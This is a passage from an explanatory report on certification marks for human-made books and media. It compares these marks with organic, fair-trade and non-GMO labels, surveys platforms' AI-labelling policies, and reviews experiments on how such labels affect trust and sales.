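The first test is encouraging for a human-made mark. A certificate that costs a cent a copy doesn't need to raise the price of a book, and a 10% rise in sales would bring in many times what the certificate costs. That gain would also tempt some people to use the mark dishonestly.

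A shopper can choose between near-identical French roasts with and without a label, but a reader who wants a favourite author's new book has no such choice. Labels probably have the largest effect where books are most interchangeable, such as in genre fiction by unknown authors, which is also where AI novels are most common.

### When the auditor works for somebody else

Organic farms hire and pay the certifiers that judge them, as do publishers that join Books by People. A certifier may therefore lose clients if it is too strict and gain them if it is known to be lenient.

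Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how letting factories choose and pay their own auditors affected the auditors' honesty in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, although taking and analysing the samples for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some evidently weren't taking all the samples.

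With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers put 473 plants into an experiment and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
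4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings.

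Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so the improvement doesn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also polluted less. The dirtiest ones cut back most, presumably because the regulator fines or closes plants far over the limit and would now find out about them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which one caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped separately, but it doesn't come from the experiment's random assignment. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the samples without a decent fee, and if no one repeated their checks, they could easily keep the fee without doing the work.

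A scheme for labeling human-made work could copy most of this. Publishers would pay into a pool, the scheme would send each sampled title to a randomly chosen reader, and a second reader would recheck one file in five. At $80 a review, auditing one title in ten and rechecking a fifth of those would cost $9.60 per registered title, about what the Authors Guild charges non-members.

It would be harder to score the readers. A second engineer can check a chimney measurement by testing the same gas with the same instruments, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between two readers of a novelist's drafts. The scheme could slip a few known fakes into the files and pay readers partly by how many they spot.

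The Gujarat prices can serve as a rough test of other certificates. An audit that costs less than the work it describes probably leaves some of that work out. A scheme that charges $10 and claims to have studied the author's drafts would need another source of money to pay for the study.

### Non-GMO: the closest parallel

"Human-made" is usually a claim that something is absent, and food has a well-known claim of that kind. The Non-GMO Project, an American nonprofit, licenses a butterfly mark for food made without genetically modified (GM) ingredients. Brands join voluntarily and pay outside reviewers, who look at ingredients and require tests of the risky ones, such as corn and soy. Because pollen drifts and trucks carry traces of their last load, the standard allows up to 0.9% GM material in most ingredients, a de minimis limit that a laboratory can check.

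The United States also has a mandatory label. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2016, and USDA wrote the rules in 2018, using the word "bioengineered" instead of the familiar "GMO". Howell, Newcomb and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*, say that the new term was meant to reduce confusion. The mandatory label and the voluntary mark now use different words, and they don't cover the same foods.

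The biggest gap is in refined food. Refining removes the modified genes from GM beet sugar, leaving the same substance as sugar from ordinary beets. USDA exempted such food from disclosure if the modified material was undetectable, and a group of grocers and campaigners sued. On 31 October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for them on this point (Wiley Rein, *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*, 2026). The judges reasoned that tests vary in sensitivity, so a negative result can't establish that the food contains no modified material.

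The same reasoning applies to a chapter written by a chatbot and then edited until no detector finds a watermark. A scheme that defined "human-made" as "no AI detected" would reward people for hiding their AI use thoroughly. The court did let USDA set a minimum amount below which food needs no label. Human-made schemes can likewise rely on detection or state how much AI use they allow, and a stated allowance is better than relying on whatever current detectors miss.

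The judges also objected to letting companies disclose through a QR code or a text message, because those methods didn't give shoppers meaningful access to the information. The EU's AI rules avoid this problem by requiring a label that people can notice without clicking. California's rules for platforms are closer to the QR code, because they let users look up a picture's provenance.

Begley, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, report that both provisions will lapse on January 1, 2028, and that the current rules apply until then. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, expects the label to spread to many processed foods. Buyers of sugar and oil will then learn less from the Non-GMO mark than they do now, because more GM products will carry a disclosure. A human-made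 label on a novel will not become less informative in this way, because the EU exempts AI fiction from labels and no court has questioned the exemption.

### Vermont's 27 days

Opponents of mandatory GM labels long argued that a label would look like a warning. Vermont's labelling law let researchers test this. It took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law overrode it 27 days later, according to IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food*. The labels stayed on many packages for months.

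In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared opinion of genetically modified (GM) food in Vermont and the rest of the United States before and after Vermont required labels on it. They used 7,871 survey responses from five dates between March 2014 and March 2017, scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the most opposed to GM food. They concluded that the labels reduced opposition in Vermont by 19%.

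The direction is plausible but the size is shaky. These are the average scores:

| Date | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Opposition to GM food in Vermont peaked just before the labels appeared, dropped sharply afterwards, and by March 2017 had returned nearly to its 2014 level. The 19% comes from a model that assumes Vermont's earlier upward trend would have continued without labels. The simple averages fell by about 8%. Kolodinsky and Lusk also compared answers to different questions. Vermonters said by phone whether they opposed GM food, while other Americans said online how worried they were that it would harm their health in the next two weeks. Subtracting the gap from before the labels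 removes any fixed difference between the questions, but not the effect of news that changes one answer more than the other.

The labels at least didn't cause a panic. Lusk's guess, Wallheimer reported for Purdue University, is that people saw the words on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine. If AI labels work the same way, they could gradually make people more relaxed about AI content. That would benefit companies that use AI and shrink the premium for human-made work.

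Attitudes may have little effect on what people buy. In a later study of students, *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, neither "GMO free" nor "contains GMOs" significantly changed the foods they said they would choose. Even students who noticed the label and thought GM food dangerous still chose it. However, most studies that ask people what they would pay find that they would pay significantly less for GM food, according to *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*. Both kinds of study mostly rely on what people say they would do, so neither is as convincing as the coffee experiment.

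### The four marks side by side

| | Organic | Fair trade | Non-GMO Project | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | The farm followed set methods | Growers got at least a set price | Almost no GM material in the ingredients | People made it, apart from permitted AI use |
| Can anyone test the product? | Partly, for residues | No, but contracts and payments leave records | Often, though not refined sugar or oil | Rarely, if a watermark survives |
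| Who pays for the check? | The farm or trader | The growers' cooperative | The brand | The author or publisher |
| Who checks? | A certifier that USDA accredits | Inspectors under a central certifying body | Outside reviewers and laboratories | Often nobody, sometimes the certifier |
| Who gains from lax checks? | Cheats, and certifiers that want to keep clients | Certifiers paid per certificate | Brands with doubtful suppliers | Sellers of AI work, and certifiers paid per title |
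| Who gets the premium? | Farmers, traders and shops | Cooperatives, though certification costs absorb much of it | Brands and shops | Authors, publishers and shops |

Grain leaves residues, invoices, weight tickets and a field of known size for a certifier to check, while text leaves much less evidence of how it was made. The closest comparison in food is refined sugar, and checking it means going back to the beets. For a book, a certifier has to ask for the drafts, the editor's corrections and their emails with the author, because nothing obliges an author to keep them. Organic farmers must keep records to stay certified, and a human-made scheme could require the same for new books, though not for old ones.

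The arithmetic that would have exposed Constant can also be applied to authors. A romance novelist who publishes 200 novels of 50,000 words in a year averages about 27,000 words a day. The Guild's limit of ten titles a year caps output much as acreage does for a farm, but it would not catch someone who publishes one AI novel a year, since a person could write that much.

A farm needs repeated checks because it grows a new crop every year and its grain can pass through several hands. A printed novel doesn't change after it is checked, so one certificate covers every copy. Reviewing the drafts once for $80 is far cheaper than paying an inspector $1,500 a year, but it can take a larger share of income. The inspector costs 1% of sales for a farm that sells $150,000 of grain, and certification took about 3% of the price of the coffee. For an author whose book earns $500, the $80 is 16%. That is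 a strong reason to audit a random sample and spread the cost, but a weak reason to audit nobody.

For all four kinds of mark, the seller pays the checker, which is the weakness that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. USDA accredits organic certifiers and can withdraw that accreditation, but nobody accredits the companies that certify human-made books.

Honest organic farmers had a clear interest in Constant's arrest because cheating hurts them, and honest novelists have the same interest in exposing fakes. Farmers can more easily act on a suspicion, because a laboratory can often test a truckload of grain, while an author who suspects a rival has only her own opinion of the prose.

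A human-made mark is closer to organic than to fair-trade certification in what its premium pays for. Writing a novel without a chatbot takes months of extra work, so part of any premium pays for that extra work. For new books, at least, honest authors would therefore stop joining before the premium disappeared. Backlist titles are already written and the mark is nearly free to add, so many of them could be sold with the mark at low prices.

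Constant's fraud was large enough for the FBI to investigate, and he was sentenced to more than ten years in prison. A federal prosecutor is unlikely to take a case about a fake mark on one self-published novel, so the certifier will probably have to punish misuse itself. It can afford a few audits and a public list of offenders much more easily than a lawsuit.

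## Getting shops, platforms and rival schemes behind a mark

A fair-trade label raised coffee sales partly because shoppers already knew what fair trade was, and people learn a mark by seeing it often. Suppose a reader buys twelve novels a year and one novel in twenty has a human-made mark. If all the marked books use the same logo, she buys one about every 20 months. If eight logos share the marked books equally, she buys a book with a given logo about once in 13 years. She will see more covers while browsing, but she will still see each logo only an eighth as often as she would see a single shared one.

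### At least eight logos

In March 2026 BBC News found at least eight initiatives offering labels such as "Proudly Human" or "No AI Was Used". Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions of "human-made" were confusing consumers and that a universal definition was essential, PetaPixel reported. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, doubted that a yes-or-no label could work, because so many ordinary tools now contain AI, and wanted certification that treats AI use as a spectrum.

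Several marks are competing for worldwide recognition, a goal that Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* compares to the global recognition of the Fair Trade mark. VerifiedHuman, which has separate standards for writers, artists, musicians and voice actors, calls its mark the global standard and likens it to "Fair Trade for coffee". Not By AI is one of the oldest marks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a music service filters AI music itself.

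No owners of rival marks seem to have merged since March. Human Authored has grown the most, because writers' associations in other countries have adopted it. The British scheme opened in March, and Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, counted more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September. The Society of Authors presented the scheme in Brussels to writers' organisations from 27 countries, hoping more of them would start their own.

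The Writers' Union of Canada opened the Human Authored mark to its members in November. Almost 3,000 of them can use it, according to *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (Entangled Text, 2026). Close to 100 authors had registered by the next morning, according to *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a newsletter by a novelist who worked on the launch.

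Using the same name in three countries is progress, but the definition still varies. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists brainstorming and outlining with AI as acceptable, although the Authors Guild cut both words from its American definition after authors complained. The Canadian scheme also excludes co-authored books, which the Guild accepts. An author who belongs to more than one association can choose between the definitions. The Canadian novelist behind the newsletter had already registered his Ontario mystery with the British scheme in May, because he also belongs to the Society of Authors.

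Publishers in other countries may not join. Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, reports that Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark. Austrian publishers rejected a blanket AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires AI use to be disclosed to the publisher, though not necessarily to readers.

Of the rival schemes, Books By People has the best-known supporters. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* carries endorsements from the novelist Margaret Atwood and from Markus Dohle, who ran Penguin Random House until 2022. A Books By People spokeswoman says more British publishers are getting in touch but gives no number, according to Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*.

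### How "organic" got one definition

American organic farmers had a similar problem in the 1980s. Groups such as California Certified Organic Farmers, founded in 1973, wrote their own standards, and states passed their own laws, starting with Oregon. By 1990 about 22 states had organic rules, which differed on basic points such as how long a field had to go without forbidden chemicals before its crops counted as organic. A company that made soup from vegetables grown in several states might have to satisfy several certifiers.

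The organic trade asked Congress for a single standard, and the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required USDA to write one. USDA's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiation or sewage sludge. USDA received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and started again. The national rules took full effect in October 2002, twelve years after the law passed.

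The law let certifiers keep their own logos, but they had to accept one another's certificates and could no longer demand stricter farming methods from anyone who wanted to use their logo. That gave "organic" one legal meaning whichever certifier's name was on the packet. It also meant that people who wanted a higher standard had to start another mark. Some farmers did so in 2018, partly because USDA was certifying vegetables grown without soil.

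Human-made marks have no such legal definition. The US Copyright Office's threshold for AI text applies only to copyright claims. The 1997 draft also shows a risk for writers' groups that want legislation, since officials may write a definition that allows what the groups wanted to keep out.

### How fair trade got one mark, then two

Fair trade unified without a law. In 1988 the Dutch organisation Solidaridad launched the Max Havelaar label for coffee from Mexican cooperatives. Before that, people mostly bought such coffee in charity shops, but the label let ordinary roasters sell it in supermarkets. Groups in other countries soon copied the idea under names such as TransFair and the Fairtrade Mark.

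In 1997 the national groups set up an umbrella body, now called Fairtrade International, to maintain common standards and certify growers. It introduced a common logo in 2002, but the American member, TransFair USA, kept its own design.

Large buyers made the fair-trade mark familiar, but they can also drop it. Starbucks began selling fair-trade coffee in its American shops in 2000, after a campaign against the company. In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's replaced the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with its own "Fairly Traded" label.

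The American group, by then called Fair Trade USA, left the umbrella body at the end of 2011. It wanted to certify coffee from large estates and from small farmers outside cooperatives, which the international rules didn't allow. It argued that this would benefit more farmers and workers. Critics replied that estates would take sales from the cooperatives the system was meant to help. They had a point, because an excess of certified coffee was already eroding growers' gains. American shoppers now see two competing fair-trade marks.

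The split was easier because the Americans already had their own logo and relationships with buyers. The Human Authored scheme is in a similar position, since each national association sets its own terms and the American one already deals directly with publishers. If the associations want to avoid a split, they should agree on who can change the definition now, while few readers know the mark.

### What shops and platforms do

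A scheme for labelling human-made work can't force a shop to show its logo. Most large platforms have rules about AI content, but these mainly cover work made by AI.

| Shop or platform | Asks the seller? | Looks for AI itself? | Tells buyers? | Filters or bans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle self-publishing | Yes | Publishes no results | No | Limits new titles per day |
| Steam | Yes | Relies mainly on developers | Yes, on the game's page | No |
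| Spotify | Yes, through distributors | For spam and impersonation | In song credits, if the artist discloses it | Removes spam and impersonation |
| Deezer | Doesn't rely on it | Yes | Yes | Keeps AI tracks out of recommendations, with a search filter due in December |
| Bandcamp | Forbids it | Relies partly on users' reports | Nothing to label | Bans it |
| YouTube | Yes, if realistic | Yes, from metadata and watermarks | Yes | No general filter |
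| Meta | Yes, for realistic video and audio | Yes, from metadata and watermarks | Yes, sometimes only in a menu | No general filter |
| TikTok | Yes, if realistic | Yes | Yes | Lets users ask to see less |

**Amazon.** Since September 2023, authors who publish through Amazon's Kindle service have had to tell the company about AI-generated text, pictures and translations, even if they edited them heavily. They don't have to disclose using AI only to polish their own writing. Amazon therefore already has this information for a very large number of books, but doesn't show it to shoppers. It also limits authors to three new titles a day. That allows more than 1,000 a year, so the limit would not have stopped the romance author with 200 AI novels.

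**Steam**, the games shop, has asked developers about AI since January 2024 and prints their answers on each game's page. In January 2026 it clarified that the question covers AI content that players see or hear, not tools that only help programmers work faster. By the summer of 2025 about 7% of Steam's games disclosed some use of AI, according to a count by Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media. Steam's disclosure rule is the nearest thing to what the gamers in Luminate's survey asked for, though it relies on developers to admit their use of AI, and dishonest ones can leave it out.

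Spotify announced in September 2025 that artists could disclose AI vocals, instruments or production in a song's credits. The information comes from distributors, the companies that deliver musicians' files to streaming services. Spotify also reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous year. The credits are useful to curious listeners, but a song is labelled only if the artist discloses the use of AI.

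**Deezer.** Deezer doesn't wait for artists to tell it. It uses its own detector, labels the albums it catches and keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, gives the figures:

- Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of everything delivered.
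- It excluded over 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and has tagged more than 14 million albums.
- AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the listening to collect royalties.

If 85% is typical, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer, partly because Deezer doesn't recommend them. AI music currently seems to be more of a problem for royalties and storage than for most people's listening. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months.

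Listeners come across some AI music without realising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's own data showed that 57% of its users had some. If Deezer's users resemble the people surveyed, at least 31% of them are wrong about their own playlists. A label on the album page evidently doesn't reach listeners who never open that page.

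Deezer's new filter will let users remove fully AI-generated music from search results. The results can still include songs made with some AI help, which Deezer's chief executive told Reuters are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Bandcamp bans music that AI generated wholly or in substantial part. Every page on the site therefore works a little like a human-made mark, at no cost to the musician, as long as buyers believe that Bandcamp enforces the ban.

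YouTube, Meta and TikTok all ask users to disclose realistic AI content and also label some of it automatically. To do this, YouTube reads Content Credentials and watermarks, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" in July 2024 after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. It later moved the label into a menu for content that people had only edited with AI. TikTok reported in November 2025 that it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos, and it introduced a setting that lets people see less AI content. The platforms' rules don't show how reliably they apply the labels.

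None of the eight appears to have a separate place for human-made marks. An author can put the logo on her cover, but a shopping page might show the cover only 160 pixels wide. A logo a tenth as wide would be 16 pixels across, about the size of a browser tab icon. Shops could display certificates separately, because the book trade's data format already has a code for human-made certificates. A scheme would probably gain more by persuading one large bookseller to show the certification next to the price than by recruiting another thousand authors.

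Some organisations can restrict AI-made work before it reaches shops. Library and Archives Canada issues Canadian ISBNs, the numbers shops use to order and track books, and has changed its policy to limit them for books created with AI, according to Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats*. Music distributors are in a similar position. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) argues that claims to be "human-first" will remain marketing until there is a neutral standard and distributors enforce disclosure. This is sensible because a distributor's rule would apply to every streaming service it supplies.

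### Would more labels overwhelm people?

Google and Meta both signed the EU's code of practice in July 2026, but both warned against too many labels. Massin wrote for Google that people will find it harder to get clear context if overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures fill online content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, wrote that a growing array of labels would end up "overwhelming people".

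Neither company gave evidence, and both would save money if there were fewer rules. But the worry is reasonable. Someone who sees "AI info" on one site, an EU icon on another and a "Human Written" stamp on a book has to learn what three labels mean, and she can't tell from any of them what a missing label means.

But this is a better argument for using the same label everywhere than for using fewer. Meta and Google could adopt the EU's free icon on all their services now. The code lets signatories design their own equivalent, so the number of labels keeps growing, and the companies that object to this have added labels of their own. In Britain, the House of Commons Library found no consensus on what a label should look like, according to Pellicano, writing for the law firm Reed Smith.

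A common icon also has drawbacks. If one symbol covers both a deepfake of a politician and a tidied-up holiday photograph, people will soon ignore it. The EU's separate "generated" and "modified" versions partly address this, and Luccioni's spectrum would go further, but buyers would have to learn each extra category.

There is more agreement about marks that only software can read. By 2 February 2027, signatories to the code's section for providers must make their detection tools work together, for example through a standard access method or a shared service, PPC Land reports. Readers would then no longer need a separate detector for each company.

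Visible labels in advertising are still far from that. In July 2026 Google gave advertisers a setting to declare AI use across five of its products. According to PPC Land, viewers see the disclosure only after they click, which is too late to meet the AI Act's requirements. Google warned that using the setting didn't guarantee compliance.

Competing human-made schemes could share one logo and print their own codes under it, much as the EU does for organic food. Packaged organic food from the EU carries the same green leaf, with a code next to it for the body that checked the producer. Shoppers need to learn only the leaf, and anyone who cares about the certifier can look up the code. The human-made schemes would first have to agree on a minimum definition, and the strictest might not want to lend their reputation to the others.

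### The EU's rule for sustainability labels

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) offers another model. Since 27 September 2026, it has banned any voluntary sustainability label that isn't based on a certification scheme or set up by a public authority. Sustainability labels promote a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Cooley (2026), a law firm, gives Fairtrade and B Corp as examples.

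The scheme behind a label has to meet four conditions:

1. It is open, on fair and transparent terms, to every trader willing and able to comply.
2. Its owner wrote the requirements in consultation with experts and others affected.
3. It has procedures for breaches, including withdrawing the label.
4. A third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, monitors compliance.

The ban is on the EU's blacklist of unfair practices, so an authority doesn't have to show that the label misled anyone. Registering a logo as a certification mark isn't enough to avoid the ban. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which isn't binding, says that the monitor and the scheme's owner must be separate legal entities. It also suggests that traders use stickers to cover non-compliant labels on old stock.

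The rule probably doesn't apply to an ordinary human-made mark, because "a person wrote this" isn't obviously an environmental or social claim. The Commission's answer on vegan labels suggests that presentation could change that, since a vegan label may count if the seller implies that vegan food is better for the planet. The directive's examples of social characteristics include adequate wages and working conditions, so the rule would be more likely to cover a mark that promised to protect authors' livelihoods than one that described only how the book was written. A scheme that advertises itself as the Fair Trade of books should take legal advice before selling in the EU.

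Most existing schemes would fail if the rule did apply, and the free badges would have to be withdrawn. Human Authored has no independent monitor in any country, and its British and Canadian versions are open only to members. Books by People does check books, but would have to hand the monitoring to a separate company.

Extending the rule to human-made marks need not make them expensive. The directive requires an objective monitoring procedure but doesn't say that someone must inspect every product, so random audits at about $8 a title might be enough, though accreditation and administration would cost extra. Even these costs would be a burden for a small writers' union that currently charges its members nothing.

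The rule would also give shops a reason to care which marks they use. Traders have to check a scheme's published terms before they display its label, so a bookseller that put a human-made logo on its own web pages would presumably have to find out who did the scheme's checks. That would weed out more bad marks than asking readers to compare eight sets of terms.

It wouldn't produce a single mark, however. The directive sets minimum standards for running a scheme but lets its owner set the criteria, so one compliant mark could allow AI outlines while another banned them. A single human-made mark would need something like the American organic law, which sets one definition that every certifier has to use.

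## What labels do to belief and sales

Even a mark with one legal definition is useless if nobody notices it or acts on it. Four measures help in judging any label, whether it is on AI content or on human work:

1. **Coverage:** how much of the content that should have the label does have it.
2. **Accuracy:** how much of the labelled content deserves the label.
3. **Understanding:** whether people know what the label means.
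4. **Effect:** whether the label changes what people believe or buy.

A label can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a platform that labelled every upload as AI-generated would have perfect coverage but poor accuracy, because it would mislabel all human-made work.

### How much gets labelled

In October 2025 Indicator tested how often platforms label AI content by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on five of them. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with theirs.

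Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 59 uploads using 17 files from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
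|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Coverage has probably improved, but the two tests used different files, and with only 17 files, one file changes a platform's score by six points. Progress is also uneven. In March YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, but in September it did not label the one OpenAI video it received.

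Uploads like these are an easy test, because the researchers left the machine-readable marks in place. Free tools could find a mark in 15 of the 17 files. People who want to deceive can remove the marks first, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied posts already on the platforms. They collected 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 by hand.

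The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the posts from these searches, and 14 of them (33%) had a label. With so few posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The median deepfake had 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

Some labels are also hard to find. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were visible on the post itself, compared with 82% of YouTube's and all of TikTok's and X's. The rest were in the description, which takes one or two clicks to open. A platform's count of billions of labels may therefore include many that few people have seen.

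### How often the label is right

Upload tests like these can't measure accuracy, because the testers uploaded nothing made by people. A full test would also include ordinary photographs, retouched photographs and handmade animation like *Tiny Grandma*, the film that YouTube wrongly labelled.

Even experts may not be able to tell by looking whether content is AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts with an AI label in which they could see no clear sign of AI. Either the labels were wrong or the fakes were good enough to fool three researchers who study AI content. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its own detection system added, but not one based on stronger evidence such as Content Credentials. That is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, though dishonest creators can also use it to remove accurate labels.

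A certifier can estimate how often its human-made mark is false by auditing a random sample of marked books. If it audits 100 and finds no false claims, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its marks are false. If its auditors recognise only half of the AI-written books they examine, that limit rises to about 6%. None of the human-made schemes seems to have published such a figure.

### What people take the words to mean

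People often read a judgement into a label, and the wording affects what that judgement is. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on wording. People correctly linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" to AI, but they took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. In another experiment, people had less trust in headlines with an AI label because they assumed that AI had written the entire text.

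Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports experiments in which identical posts got less engagement when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated. The drop was significantly smaller for "AI-enhanced" posts, which supports having a separate label for partial AI use.

According to the review in *Unspectacular Feed*, readers say they prefer detailed disclosures on news articles, but those who got them checked sources more often, trusted the article less and were less willing to subscribe. Checking sources is good for readers, but the risk of losing subscribers gives publishers a reason to choose vague labels.

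*Unspectacular Feed*, from November 2026, tests a system that replaces the yes-or-no label with credits. People who post a picture mark the areas that AI generated and give the technique and the reason for using it. They can also attach the original photograph. Viewers can blur the AI-made areas, read the result of an automatic detector and see how that person has credited earlier posts.

Fifteen creators each used the system to post three pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran, and fifteen viewers each judged nine posts. Creators said the credits helped them explain their choices precisely, and viewers became more aware of partial edits. But viewers who approved of a post's credits didn't consistently trust what the picture showed, which is reasonable because credits describe where a picture came from, not whether what it shows is true. The study had too few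 viewers to measure how much better the credits work than a plain label. People who set out to deceive also won't fill in the form.

Labels can also change how people work. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes two experiments in which people made images with an AI tool. When they expected the result to carry a disclosure, most left more of the work to the AI because they feared that audiences wouldn't recognise their contribution. A plain "AI" label may therefore lead people to put less of their own work into images. A label that credits the human part might avoid this, but the experiments didn't show that it would.

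### One article and 3,861 readers

The best evidence on belief comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Unlike most experiments on labels, this one used a random sample of 3,861 British adults.

All participants read the same article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, laid out like a BBC News page. For a randomly chosen half, it ended with a small "AI" icon and the words "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

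| Question | Scale | Change caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the article? | 5 points | −0.16 |
| How interested are you in learning more? | 4 points | −0.10 |
| Would you support the policy? | 5 points | −0.02, not significant |
| How concerned are you about online misinformation? | 5 points | −0.01, not significant |

Perceived accuracy fell by about 4% of the range between the lowest and highest answers. Readers trusted the article slightly less, but the label did not measurably change their view of the policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

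The penalty might shrink as people get used to AI. Half of the sample read a short explanation of generative AI and how news media use it before they read the article. This made the label less damaging, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and by 0.08 among those who had. In mid-2024, when the survey took place, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

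The experiment tested only one article and one label, which named a specific product. The label came at the end of the article, which would be too late under the EU's rules. A label next to the headline might have a larger effect, since people would read all of the article with it in mind.

### Trust in what has no label

If some posts have a warning, people may assume that somebody has checked the others. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), they first found it with warnings on disputed news, and it persisted even after they explained to participants how the warnings worked.

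Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the pictures were AI-made. The claim was true in six of the 12 posts with AI-made pictures and in six of the other 12. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made picture. In another group, a third of the labels were wrong.

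Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for. People rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with genuine photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels, although that difference was only just statistically significant.

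People seemed to take the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true", even in the group with many wrong labels. Of those who had seen only correct labels, 67% thought that some AI pictures had gone unlabelled, compared with 72% of those who had seen unlabelled AI pictures. People are suspicious of labels in general, but that doesn't help them spot the wrong ones.

There is some evidence against the effect. An earlier experiment on news headlines, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found that AI labels did not make people trust unlabelled headlines more. The results may differ because pictures persuade people differently from text. Wang and colleagues also found that labels didn't raise general concern about misinformation, but this is weaker evidence because each person read only one article and so couldn't compare labelled and unlabelled ones.

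Buyers on the digital art platform described earlier, who were spending real money, also treated a missing label as a good sign. The effect probably exists for pictures, though it is small in experiments. It matters most when many fakes go unlabeled. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, the other two-thirds may be slightly more believable than they would have been without any labels. The most harmful deepfakes are the most likely to benefit, because their makers have the strongest reason to remove the marks.

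### People credit the art they like to people

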